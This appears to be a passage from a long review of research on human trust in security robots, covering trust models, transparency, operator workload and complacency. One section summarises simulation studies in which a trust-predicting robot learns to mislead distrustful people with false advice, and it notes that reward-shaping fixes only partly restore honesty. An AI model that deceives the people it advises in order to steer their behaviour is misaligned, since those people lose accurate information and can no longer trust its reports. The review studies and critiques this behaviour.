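Without a good starting estimate, adapting clearly increased trust and agreement. It also reduced frustration, and participants felt they had performed better. The differences in actual performance were not statistically significant in either experiment, but the groups were small and the scores varied widely, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

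When the robot started with a good estimate, adapting made no significant difference to trust or agreement. Participants intended to rely less on the adapting robot than on the one that did not learn (3.7 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suggest that its small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable. A security firm might therefore get most of the benefit by finding out its operators' priorities before setting up the robot. In many cases the firm should set those priorities itself, because an operator's taste for caution is a poor reason to question more or fewer members of the public.

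These results are less well replicated than three papers would suggest, because the 2024 chapter reports the same 24 students and the 12 engineering students may also be among them. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the first results, and the design was the same. The human experiments also do not test the simulation's prediction that matching priorities matters less when danger is low, because gunmen were in 57.5% of the buildings throughout the 24-student experiment.

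### Agreement without reliance

The students followed the advice of the robot that did not learn in 70% of buildings, although their average trust in it was only 0.42 and had fallen to 0.33 by the end. Following advice that often doesn't require much trust. The group's model of behaviour assumes that a person follows the robot automatically with a probability equal to her trust, t, and otherwise decides for herself. If her own decision would match the advice with probability q, she agrees with the robot with probability

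t + (1 − t)q

With trust of 0.42 and a q of 0.5, this is 71%, close to the actual rate. But a student who ignored the robot and happened to match its advice in 70% of buildings would produce much the same record. Students did not record a decision before seeing the advice, so the experiments can't distinguish following the robot from agreeing with it by chance.

Bhat and colleagues think the students mostly made their own decisions. The drone's scan usually gave them enough information, and they seem to have made much the same choices whichever robot they had. On this account, the adapting robot won more agreement because it learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. This would also explain why trust rose without a clear improvement in performance.

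If so, the experiment is good evidence that people trust a robot that agrees with them, but weak evidence that they rely on it. An operator could like working with such a robot and learn nothing from it. It's reasonable for the robot to adopt her view of how much time is worth spending to avoid an injury, but if it also adopted her judgement of which people look dangerous, it would repeat her errors and make her more confident in them. Designers would need to separate the two, which is difficult when the robot sees only her final decisions. For example, an operator who sends guards to every man in a hood may be cautious in general, or may wrongly think that hoods are a sign of danger.

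### A robot that gains by misleading people

A robot that predicts how trust affects people's behaviour can use the prediction to choose its advice. Guo and colleagues found in simulation that this could give the robot an incentive to mislead the people it advises.

The mission has 15 sites, and the robot recommends whether to wear heavy protective gear. The simulated person follows the advice with a probability equal to her average trust. The researchers compared two models of what she does otherwise. In the "disuse" model, she ignores the robot and uses her own judgement. In the "reverse psychology" model, she does the opposite of what it recommends.

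Suppose the robot is certain that a site is dangerous. In the simulation, the team's penalty for time and injury is 61 points if the person enters with gear and 110 if she enters without it. If her trust is 0.2 and she uses reverse psychology, she does the opposite of what the robot advises 80% of the time. Honest advice to wear the gear then leads to an average penalty of about 100 points, while telling her that she doesn't need it leads to an average of about 71.

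When the person then finds the threat, she sees that the advice was wrong and trusts the robot even less. She becomes even more likely to do the opposite of what it advises next time, so the robot gains even more by misleading her. Because failures change trust faster than successes, the robot can quickly push people into a distrust that it can predict. It therefore starts misleading them even when their trust is slightly above one half.

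None of this happened under the disuse model. False advice can't influence a person who ignores the robot, and when she does follow its advice, honest advice serves the team better.

Guo and colleagues propose giving the robot an extra reward for correct advice, worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. In their simulations, the robot then advised honestly in most situations while many sites remained, but it could still mislead a distrustful person at the end. The reward's effect on mission results depended on how much people trusted the robot at the start. For reverse-psychology users with an initial trust of 0.67 and an accurate robot, the average loss per mission hardly changed over 10,000 runs of each version, rising from 798 to 801 points. With an initial trust of 0.33, it rose from 768 to 833, while trust at the end was 0.35 instead of 0.22.

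In a later paper, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) let the designer limit how much performance the robot may give up. The robot receives a bonus when trust rises and a penalty when it falls. Over a whole mission, these largely cancel out, so the total depends only on trust at the start and end. This let the researchers prove that the expected performance loss stays within the limit. Under a tight limit, the robot still misled people in many situations, and it became honest in most of them only when the limit was generous.

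Both papers study only simulated people. The first cites evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on one another, but neither tests whether distrustful operators do the opposite of what a robot recommends. When the airport screeners described earlier doubted the detector, they relied on their own reading of the X-ray, which is closer to disuse than to doing the opposite. An operator who always did the opposite would have to believe that the robot was wrong more often than right, and few operators would have reason to believe that unless the robot had been misleading them.

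The result is still a useful warning about what designers ask a robot to maximise. A robot that chooses its advice for its effect on the operator will be honest only as long as honesty serves that objective. Bhat and colleagues argue that their own model of behaviour, in which a distrustful person decides for herself, removes the incentive to manipulate trust as long as the robot and the person have the same priorities. A security firm could avoid the problem more directly by requiring the robot to report its actual estimate of the threat, regardless of how the operator is likely to react.

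### Working with two aids of unequal reliability

Many operators receive reports from more than one machine, such as a patrol robot and a fixed camera. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, studied this with a simulation in which unmanned ground vehicles searched an office building. Participants watched video clips that showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a homemade bomb or an empty room, and received recommendations from two aids.

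The participants adjusted their trust and reliance to how reliable each aid was. But when one aid was better than the other, the reliability of each also affected how people judged and used the other. The size and direction of this effect depended on whether people believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. An operator's response to a patrol robot's alarm may therefore depend partly on how well the camera next to it has been working. Adding a cheap, unreliable sensor to a good system could change how operators treat the rest of the system.

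Ross also found that after an obvious error, people were less likely to agree with the next recommendation from a human teammate than from a robot that had made the same error. This goes against the idea that people always forgive humans more readily than machines, but the errors occurred in a simulation where a wrong decision harmed nobody.

The basic Beta model can't account for such effects, because it calculates trust in a robot from that robot's record alone. Guo and Yang have since extended it so that trust can spread between several people and robots.

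### What predicts trust in a robot

Single experiments like these do not show which influences on trust matter most in general. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined the studies available at the time and grouped the possible influences by whether they concern the robot, the person or the environment. It analysed correlations and experiments separately. The correlation r measures how closely a factor is associated with trust, from −1 to 1. The effect size d is the difference in trust between experimental groups, in standard deviations.

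| Type of factor | Correlation with trust, r (papers) | Experimental effect on trust, d (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Hancock and colleagues conclude that the robot itself, and above all its performance, has the greatest influence on trust. Performance includes reliability and false alarms, while the robot's other attributes include its personality, its closeness to the person and how humanlike it is. This conclusion is plausible and fits the Beta model's focus on successes and failures, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding by Desai and colleagues that people's own actions mattered more.

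Some of the figures rest on little evidence. The experimental effect of performance comes from only two studies, one of them Ross's thesis. The two experiments on personal characteristics had effects of 0.01 and −0.88, so an average near zero is a poor summary of them. The correlations also varied far more between papers than chance would explain, so the averages may not apply to a particular robot or task. A 2021 update by Hancock and other colleagues covered more studies and found significant predictors in all three categories, including characteristics of the person.

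Hancock and colleagues included only studies that measured trust as an outcome, so their results concern attitudes rather than reliance. For example, attributes such as humanlike appearance had a moderate effect on trust in the experiments they combined, but in the online drone mission, people deferred to a talking box about as often as to a robot with a face.

Distrust can also lead people to reject a robot altogether. Hancock and colleagues cite SWORD, an American military robot sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in dangerous situations. Because it went unused, it had no chance to regain their trust. Participants in the Michigan missions could reject individual recommendations but kept receiving them, so even the students who trusted the adviser least had the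 chance to change their minds.

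## What robots tell operators about their reasons

An operator can learn from a robot's record how often it is right, but she needs information about the current alert to judge whether it is right this time. Suppose a patrol robot reports a possible break-in at a loading dock. It could add that its microphone picked up breaking glass, that it treats breaking glass at night as a sign of burglary, or that it estimates a 60% chance of burglary. Researchers call such disclosures transparency.

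### Evidence, reasoning and confidence

A robot's evidence, reasoning and confidence can each mislead an operator who sees one without the others. For example, a robot might scout a building where there is a 30% chance that a gunman is inside. Its camera misses 30% of gunmen but never raises a false alarm, and this time it detects nobody.

If the robot reports only its evidence, the operator reads that the camera found no gunmen, which sounds reassuring. If it also explains its reasoning, she learns that the camera often misses people, so the chance of a gunman has fallen only to

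(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.11

If the robot reports only its confidence, the operator reads that the building is 89% likely to be safe. This is the most convenient form of report, but the figure is correct only if the robot uses an accurate estimate of how often its camera misses gunmen. If it used an estimate of just 5% when the true rate was higher, it would report 98%, and an operator who saw only that figure could not detect the mistake.

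*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, a review for the Australian defence department by Bhaskara (2017), describes a model of agent transparency that Jessie Chen and other researchers proposed in 2014 and that many of the experiments use. At the lowest level, a machine shows its current state, its goal and the action it proposes. The next level adds its reasons. The highest level adds what the machine expects to happen and how uncertain it is. Chen's group accepts that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome.

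Knowing what a robot's judgement depends on also helps operators when something goes wrong. Bhaskara gives the example of a robot that combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors. If someone tampers with the sensors, an operator who knows that the robot uses them can take over. Similarly, an operator who knows that a patrol robot finds people by their body heat can be more careful when it raises no alarm on a very hot day.

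### Weapons, faces and voices

The evidence a robot reports can be physical, such as the outline of a gun in an X-ray image, or psychological, such as an angry face. In an experiment published in 2022, 118 American psychology students each worked with a simulated robot that reported only one of these kinds. Each student played a soldier who travelled a convoy's route through a town and looked for signs of terrorism at 24 stops. After about 20 seconds at each stop, the screen showed the robot's verdict, safe or threatening, and its reason. Physical reasons included chemical traces, heat readings and weapon shapes on X-ray, while psychological reasons included agitated speech and a warm face that suggested stress. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in the verdict and how likely they were to act on it.

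The researchers also varied how dangerous each street looked. The calmest streets had new buildings and one suspicious object. The most dangerous had boarded windows, smoke, abandoned packages and people who seemed ready to fight. This had by far the largest effect on trust, which averaged around 4 when the verdict matched the look of the street and about 2.5 when it didn't.

The type of evidence had no significant effect on trust overall. Students trusted the physical evidence more only when the robot reported a threat in a calm street. That result comes from a single scene, which showed seven people near a bus stop. One group read that an X-ray camera had found a weapon, and the other read that software had detected agitated speech, which the students couldn't hear.

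The researchers regard this pattern as fairly rational, since an alarm is more likely to be right where threats are common. But a street's appearance justifies a difference in trust only if it is a good guide to how common threats are. Boarded windows are weak evidence of a bomb. An operator who treated them as strong evidence would accept more false alarms about people in poor neighbourhoods. She would also doubt the robot most when it had detected a threat she couldn't see, which is when its help would be most useful.

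The scenes had no correct answers, and the students received no feedback and made no decisions that could have gone wrong, so their ratings cannot count as over-reliance or under-reliance.

### The Robot Threat Assessment scale

Before the mission, the students completed the Robot Threat Assessment scale (RoTA), which measures how people regard security robots. It describes 20 military and security scenes. In ten of them a robot analyses physical evidence, for example by detecting traces of explosives. In the other ten it makes a psychological analysis, for example by detecting aggression in a face. For each scene, people rate on an eight-point scale:

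- how far the robot is making a psychological judgement
- how confident they are that its analysis is correct
- how likely they are to act on its recommendation.

In an earlier study that used only written scenes, people trusted the physical analyses more than the psychological ones. This result did not recur in the simulated mission, but students whose scale scores showed more confidence in the psychological scenes gave higher trust ratings to the robot that read faces and voices (r = 0.42). Those scores were not significantly related to trust in the robot that detected weapons and chemicals (r = −0.10).

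The researchers suggest this is because people think of one robot as a teammate and the other as an advanced tool, and bring different attitudes to each. This is less convincing given that confidence in the *physical* scenes also predicted trust mainly in the robot that read faces and voices (r = 0.45, compared with 0.11 for the other robot), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A simpler explanation is that general faith in security robots matters more when the evidence is hard to judge.

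Students also tended to trust the robot less if they disliked the idea of interacting with robots (r = −0.29) or thought that machines either work perfectly or are useless (r = −0.27). Trust had no clear connection with how anxious the scenes made them.

The researchers suggest that employers could use such scales to select operators with moderate attitudes or to adapt training for people who start out too trusting or too suspicious. Training seems the safer use, because a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in trust. The experiment also doesn't show that people with moderate scores make fewer mistakes.

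### Inferring hostile intent

The students accepted psychological evidence about as readily as physical evidence, but the experimenters had made up all the readings. The study therefore did not test whether a real robot could infer hostile intent, and there are strong reasons to doubt that one could.

To judge from a man's warm face that he is a threat, a robot must infer that he is stressed, and then that he is stressed because he plans to hurt someone. But he may be ill, late, or out of breath from running, and an attacker may be calm.

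Even a perfect detector of agitation would be of little use at the stadium in the earlier example, where 10 of 100,000 visitors are threats. Suppose 8 of the 10 threats and 5% of everyone else are agitated. The robot would flag those 8 and about 5,000 harmless people, so only 0.16% of its alarms would be real. The false alarms come from the weak connection between agitation and attack, so better sensors could not reduce them.

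If a robot reports a knife in a man's bag, a guard can look in the bag and find out whether the robot was right, although a knife doesn't establish intent, since the man may be a chef. If the robot reports that a man has hostile intentions and he turns out to be unarmed, the guard still doesn't know whether the robot was wrong. The operator would therefore get very little feedback on how far to trust reports of intent.

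Until someone shows how often robots judge intent correctly, a robot would do better to report what a man did, such as trying four car doors, than to label him hostile. The operator can then check the behaviour on video and decide what it means.

### Explanations from a robot with a faulty camera

An explanation can make an operator more willing to accept a robot's judgement without helping her tell whether it is right. Experiments can separate the two effects only if the robot is sometimes wrong.

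*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) used a search task similar to the Michigan one. It analysed results from 140 people recruited online, who each completed three missions of eight buildings. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the participant chose whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

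About half of the participants had a robot that was always right. The rest had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so the robot declared some dangerous buildings safe. Some participants received only the robot's verdict. Others also received its confidence as a percentage, or the readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The software filled in sentence templates with values from the calculation behind each verdict, so the explanations matched the robot's actual reasons.

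The same researchers also tested a version that reported the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. The table shows the results for the faulty robot, including two columns of estimates calculated from the published averages.

| Explanation | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Right advice followed (estimate) | Wrong advice followed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
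| None | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52% | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensors | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43% | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensors | 81.5% | 87.0% | 94% | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97% | 96% | 28% |

The estimates compare two figures, "advice followed" and "correct decisions". Following right advice adds equally to both, so any difference between them must come from wrong advice. In the confidence group, correct decisions were 7.3 percentage points higher than advice followed, so people rejected wrong advice more often than they followed it, by 7.3% of all their decisions. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate in this scenario at 16.7%. If that rate applied to everyone with the faulty robot, people in the confidence group rejected wrong advice in 12.0% of their decisions and followed it in 4.7%, which means they followed 28% of the wrong advice they received.

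The estimates are uncertain because people repeated buildings after dying in the task, and the robot's error rate may have differed between groups. The main result doesn't depend on the error rate, though. If people made correct decisions more often than they followed the advice, they must have rejected more than half of the wrong advice. By this test, people given no explanation or two sensor readings followed most of the wrong advice, while those given three readings or a confidence figure rejected most of it.

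The good explanations therefore reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Measuring only how often people agreed with the robot would have missed this, because the differences in agreement were not statistically significant.

The two-sensor explanation probably failed because it gave people no way to recognise a mistake. When the camera missed a gunman, the robot reported that it had detected no gunmen, just as it did in an empty building. The microphone helped because it could pick up a hostile conversation in a building where the camera had found nobody. The confidence figure worked because it fell when the sensors disagreed, so people could learn to be careful whenever it was low. An explanation can help an operator reject the robot's wrong judgements only if it tends to differ from the explanations given for right ones.

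Operators can't rely on their own sense of how well they understand a robot. People who received only a confidence figure rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for those who received no explanation. Wang and colleagues found this worrying, because the figure contains no information about how the robot works. These people would not have known that the camera needed repair.

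An employer could also misread trust ratings. Average trust in the faulty robot rose from 4.3 to more than 6 out of 7 when it gave either of the good explanations, almost as high as trust in the robot that never made a mistake. People may have been rating the robot's usefulness rather than its accuracy. That would be sensible, because a robot that is sometimes wrong but shows when to doubt it can be nearly as useful as one that is always right.

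Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was perfect. People rejected 7% of its advice when it gave no explanation and 12% when it stated its confidence, so explanations did not appear to reduce under-reliance on it.

Security operators might benefit less than these participants did. The faulty robot's only errors were missed threats, whereas most of a patrol robot's errors are false alarms. Participants also found out at every building whether the robot had been right, so they could learn how much confidence was enough. Exclusions may also account for some of the benefit. In the combined data, all 18 people excluded for incomplete answers had received explanations, so the results may leave out people who found the messages confusing or tiresome. Wang and colleagues collected workload ratings but reported neither these nor response times.

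Explanations can also increase trust without helping people judge a particular case. Wang and colleagues contrast their robot with the aid in an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, where people were given an explanation of the aid's possible errors before they started. That explanation, which served more as an excuse, increased people's trust in the aid but gave them no new information for deciding whether to accept its next answer.

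### Explaining a plan

A robot may also recommend what to do about a threat. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct several unmanned vehicles in simulated military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence, which participants received in messages.

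Every participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. The lowest showed only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of each vehicle. The highest also showed where the agent was uncertain, for example about how fog would affect speed.

According to Bhaskara, people accepted correct recommendations about 76% of the time at the lowest level of transparency, 87% when they saw the reasons and 89% when they also saw the uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues found that overall performance, which included rejecting bad plans as well as accepting good ones, also improved with transparency. The explanations therefore probably did more than make people more likely to accept any recommendation. Neither workload nor response time increased.

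The reasons may have helped because they showed participants what the agent had left out. Someone who had just read a new order from the commander could see that the agent's reasons did not mention it. A security operator might use reasons in the same way. Suppose a robot reports a break-in and gives as its reason that people are in the building after closing time. If the operator knows that the cleaners come at ten, she can dismiss the alert. A confidence figure of 78% would not have helped her, because the robot had no information about the cleaners when it calculated the figure.

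This suggests that disclosing a robot's confidence is most useful for errors the robot can anticipate, such as those caused by conflicting sensor readings. Disclosing its evidence and reasons is more useful when the operator has information the robot lacks.

### When more information stops helping

Adding information to the reasons has had mixed results. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied how the amount of reasoning an agent shows affects complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Bhaskara reviews a convoy experiment by the same researchers in which an agent recommended route changes. People were marginally better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. They did no better when it also showed how old the fog report was.

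Knowing the age of a report seems to have left people unsure what to conclude, although it ought to be useful, since fog can clear in an hour. A patrol robot could cause the same difficulty by reporting that it last saw an open door 40 minutes ago. The operator would need to know roughly how quickly the situation there usually changes.

Information about uncertainty has also had mixed results. In another experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They understood the situation better when they saw the robot's reasons and the outcomes it predicted, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed its uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty did not increase trust any further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found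 that operators managing unmanned vehicles performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, although the interface seemed less usable. A firm that lets operators choose the display they like best might therefore end up with the one they perform worse with.

The form of the information may explain some of these differences. Wang and colleagues gave people a percentage, which they could compare with what they found in each building. Other displays used faint symbols or a sentence stating that something was uncertain. An operator could tell from these that the machine might be wrong, but not how likely that was.

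Explanations also take time to read. Mercado and colleagues found no extra workload, but their agent gave one recommendation at a time. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants followed explanations from several drones. However the explanations were designed, participants reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort when several events happened at once and at least one drone failed to respond correctly. The events themselves probably caused some of this increase. Short messages that paired each event with the drone's response helped people tell the drones apart.

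### Descriptions written by language models

Software that combines image recognition with a language model can describe a scene in ordinary sentences. A robot with such software could report that a man in a dark jacket has walked past the same door three times and looked through the window. Such a description could save the operator time and is easier to check against the video than a label such as "suspicious behaviour".

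The results for Wang and colleagues' robot do not automatically apply to explanations written by a language model. That robot explained itself with templates that drew on the calculation behind its verdict. If one program raises an alarm and a language model then writes a reason for it, the reason may have nothing to do with what set off the alarm. For example, the detector might have reacted to a shadow, while the language model, given the same picture and the word "intruder", describes a man's posture as furtive. The operator would then have a plausible reason to believe a false alarm.

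A robot could describe the same picture as "he has his hand in his pocket" or "he is concealing something", but the second description includes a judgement that the operator is supposed to make. A firm could reduce this problem by having the robot describe only visible actions and by showing the description, like the robot's verdict, after the operator has recorded her own view.

Developers can test whether a robot's description reflects the cause of an alarm by editing the image. If the robot reports a threat because of a crowbar in a man's hand, removing the crowbar from the image should usually stop the alarm. If the alarm continues, the crowbar was not the reason, or not the only one.

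That test evaluates the robot. To find out whether the descriptions help, a firm would need to show operators a mix of true and false alarms, with and without descriptions, and count how many of each they accept.

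## Supervising several robots through long, uneventful shifts

An explanation or a confidence figure helps an operator only if she has time to read it. When alarms arrive faster than she can examine them, she has to either send a guard based on the robot's judgement alone or close the alarm without checking it, whether or not she trusts the robot.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with the robot, including working out what is happening.

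fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

The added 1 is the robot she is dealing with while the others run.

Suppose each patrol robot raises 6 alarms an hour and the operator needs 2 minutes for each. One robot takes 12 minutes of every hour, so five robots fill the hour and leave her no time to answer the phone or write reports. Spending 2 minutes on an alarm that comes every 10 minutes leaves a neglect time of 8 minutes, so the formula also gives a fan-out of 8/2 + 1, or 5.

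The formula uses averages, so it works best if alarms arrive evenly spaced. Real alarms bunch together. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 2 minutes, standard queueing theory gives these waits:

| Robots | Time spent on alarms each hour | Average wait before the operator looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 2 | 24 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 3 | 36 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
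| 4 | 48 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 60 minutes | keeps growing through the shift |

A thief can break a car window and leave in less than 4 minutes, so three robots may be a more sensible limit than five. The waits would be longer if some alarms took much more time than others, or if one event, such as a crowd leaving a concert, set off every robot at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would occupy a shared operator for only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Delays matter less for those robots because they can pause until someone helps them.

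Interaction time is also fixed in the formula, but Olsen and Goodrich expect it to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to choose which robot to attend to and then work out where it is and what it has been doing. They suggest that this second step probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are.

Distrust further reduces the number of robots an operator can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who trust a robot less intervene sooner, which shortens its neglect time. If the operator in the example also checked each robot's video for one minute in every ten, each robot would take up 18 minutes of her time per hour, and she could supervise only three.

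Published estimates vary widely with the task:

- In a simulated search task, adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which summarises a study by Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*.
- *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not.
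- *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots.
- Pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a control system for inspection drones, found that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. The measured interaction times imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12.

Most of this work is about telling robots where to go. Checking their judgements takes extra time, which designers can easily leave out of their plans. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of robots that explored tunnels and reported the objects they found. Its designers expected the human supervisor to do very little, but at the first field event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. A security firm that bases its staffing on how often robots get stuck would also fail to allow time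 for checking their judgements. The Atlanta company that says it keeps a person connected to every robot avoids this problem, but pays one salary per robot.

### Choosing where to look

An operator with several robots has to decide which robot's video to watch. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of choosing, using the example of a guard with a bank of cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, the guard doesn't have to choose, but a fast intruder can slip past while another camera is on the screen. If the guard chooses, she may choose better, but choosing takes time. If software picks the camera with the most movement, it will show her waving trees on a windy night.

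Software that directs an operator's attention can still be useful. Crandall and colleagues ran four experiments with 80 people managing several robots and concluded that such software helped.

An alert also draws attention away from everything else. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, asked 16 young adults to supervise a simulated drone and a ground vehicle on a reconnaissance mission. The participants had to identify targets, reroute the ground vehicle around obstacles, answer radio messages and press a key whenever an icon on the map jumped to a new position. They noticed 35% of the jumps while they were working with the drone, but only 13% of those that came just as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed to show that it needed help.

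An operator could miss an intruder on one screen because a robot on another had just raised a false alarm. A display that kept a marker on anything that had recently moved would let her spot the movement afterwards.

### Vigilance on a quiet night

Too little work also causes misses. Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, declines over a watch. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. This decline adds to the effect of rarity described earlier, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in a short session.

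*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) notes that operators can become bored and their vigilance can lapse when automation takes over too much of their work. A patrol robot that handles routine events by itself could therefore leave its operator less prepared for unusual ones.

The clock test resembles only the part of the job in which an operator watches video to catch what the robot misses. She may have to do this for perhaps eight hours while almost nothing happens. She doesn't need to watch constantly when she is only waiting for alarms, because a sound can alert her. If a firm expects her to catch the robot's misses, it should rotate her between the screen and other work; otherwise, it should stop counting her as a safeguard against them.

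### When skipping a check is complacent

Complacency, or checking less often than the error rate warrants, differs from tiredness because an operator can be complacent while wide awake and busy. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

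Operators tend to check a robot less when it is reliable, especially when its reliability never varies. An operator whose robot has been right for six months has learned, correctly, that most checks find nothing.

Skipping most checks can be the right decision. Suppose a robot reports that a floor is clear, and one such report in 1,000 is wrong. If a check takes a minute, checking every report costs almost 17 hours of work for each intruder found, even if the operator never overlooks one on the video. That may be worthwhile in a bank vault but hardly in a stairwell where people sometimes sleep. In general, a check is worth making if

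probability that the robot is wrong × harm a check would prevent > cost of the check

How much a check delays other work also depends on how busy the operator is. An operator supervising one robot on a quiet night can easily spare a minute, but with four robots, a minute spent on an empty floor makes other alarms wait. The same operator could reasonably check often in the first case and rarely in the second.

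Missed failures are weak evidence of complacency, because an operator who sensibly checks one report in ten will miss about nine in ten of the robot's errors. To identify complacency, researchers need to record what operators check and compare it with what they should have checked.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey measured how thoroughly people checked an automated aid's diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Participants had to click on a reading to see it, and it vanished after 10 seconds, so the clicks recorded what each person had looked at. The researchers listed the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis and calculated the share that participants opened.

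On average, participants opened 60% of the relevant readings. Treating anything below 100% as complacent is strict, because participants also had two other tasks and the aid had diagnosed every fault correctly up to then. But the measure did predict errors. The last diagnosis of the session was false, and 74% of participants followed it. They had opened 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who caught the error.

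A fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, but either did not take the evidence in or did not act on it. A security firm that judged how careful its operators were by logging which clips they opened would miss this failure.

### Practice with a robot that fails

Bahner and colleagues tested one remedy, letting trainees experience the aid's failures. They analysed results from 23 engineering students, all of whom had been warned that the aid might fail. In training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed. The aid worked perfectly for the rest.

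Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid reported the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave the false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the aid's second miss | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

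A warning alone did little to help people catch the first miss. The group that had only been warned then caught most of the second misses, so experiencing one real miss was as effective as the training. The training let people learn before a real miss happened. This is more valuable in security than in the simulation, where a missed fault soon pushed the cabin's readings out of range. A security operator may never find out that her robot missed a burglar, so without training she could go on overlooking its misses for years.

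The training improved only what it covered. People who had experienced missed faults watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, but checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people trained with false diagnoses instead checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely while the aid was silent. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make the same distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, between missing advice, which exposes complacency, and incorrect advice, which exposes automation bias. Training should therefore include both an intruder the robot fails to report and a harmless person it reports as a threat.

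The groups were small. The percentages for the first miss are consistent with 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11. The test also came straight after the training, so it can't show whether the effect would last through months of quiet nights. People trained with an aid that misses one fault in five may also learn to expect too many misses. The exposed group opened about a third more readings, which would waste attention with a robot that almost never fails.

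Another remedy is to hand the task back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit as well established. A patrol robot could send its video without labels for ten minutes each hour while the operator did the detecting. The firm could also use her errors in that time to estimate how well she does without the robot's labels.

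### Artificial threats

Airports keep showing screeners simulated threats after training ends. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual, then sees a message that the threat was artificial or that she missed one. This gives her practice and feedback, and the airport a record of her hit rate.

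It also makes threats appear far more often. By the estimate given earlier, about 1% to 2% of images at a real checkpoint contain explosives, nearly all of them fake. If one bag in 100 contains a fake and one in 10 million a real bomb, a screener sees 100,000 fakes for every real bomb. This may help, because it resembles the one remedy for missed rare targets that worked for Wolfe's group, though that remedy also increased false alarms.

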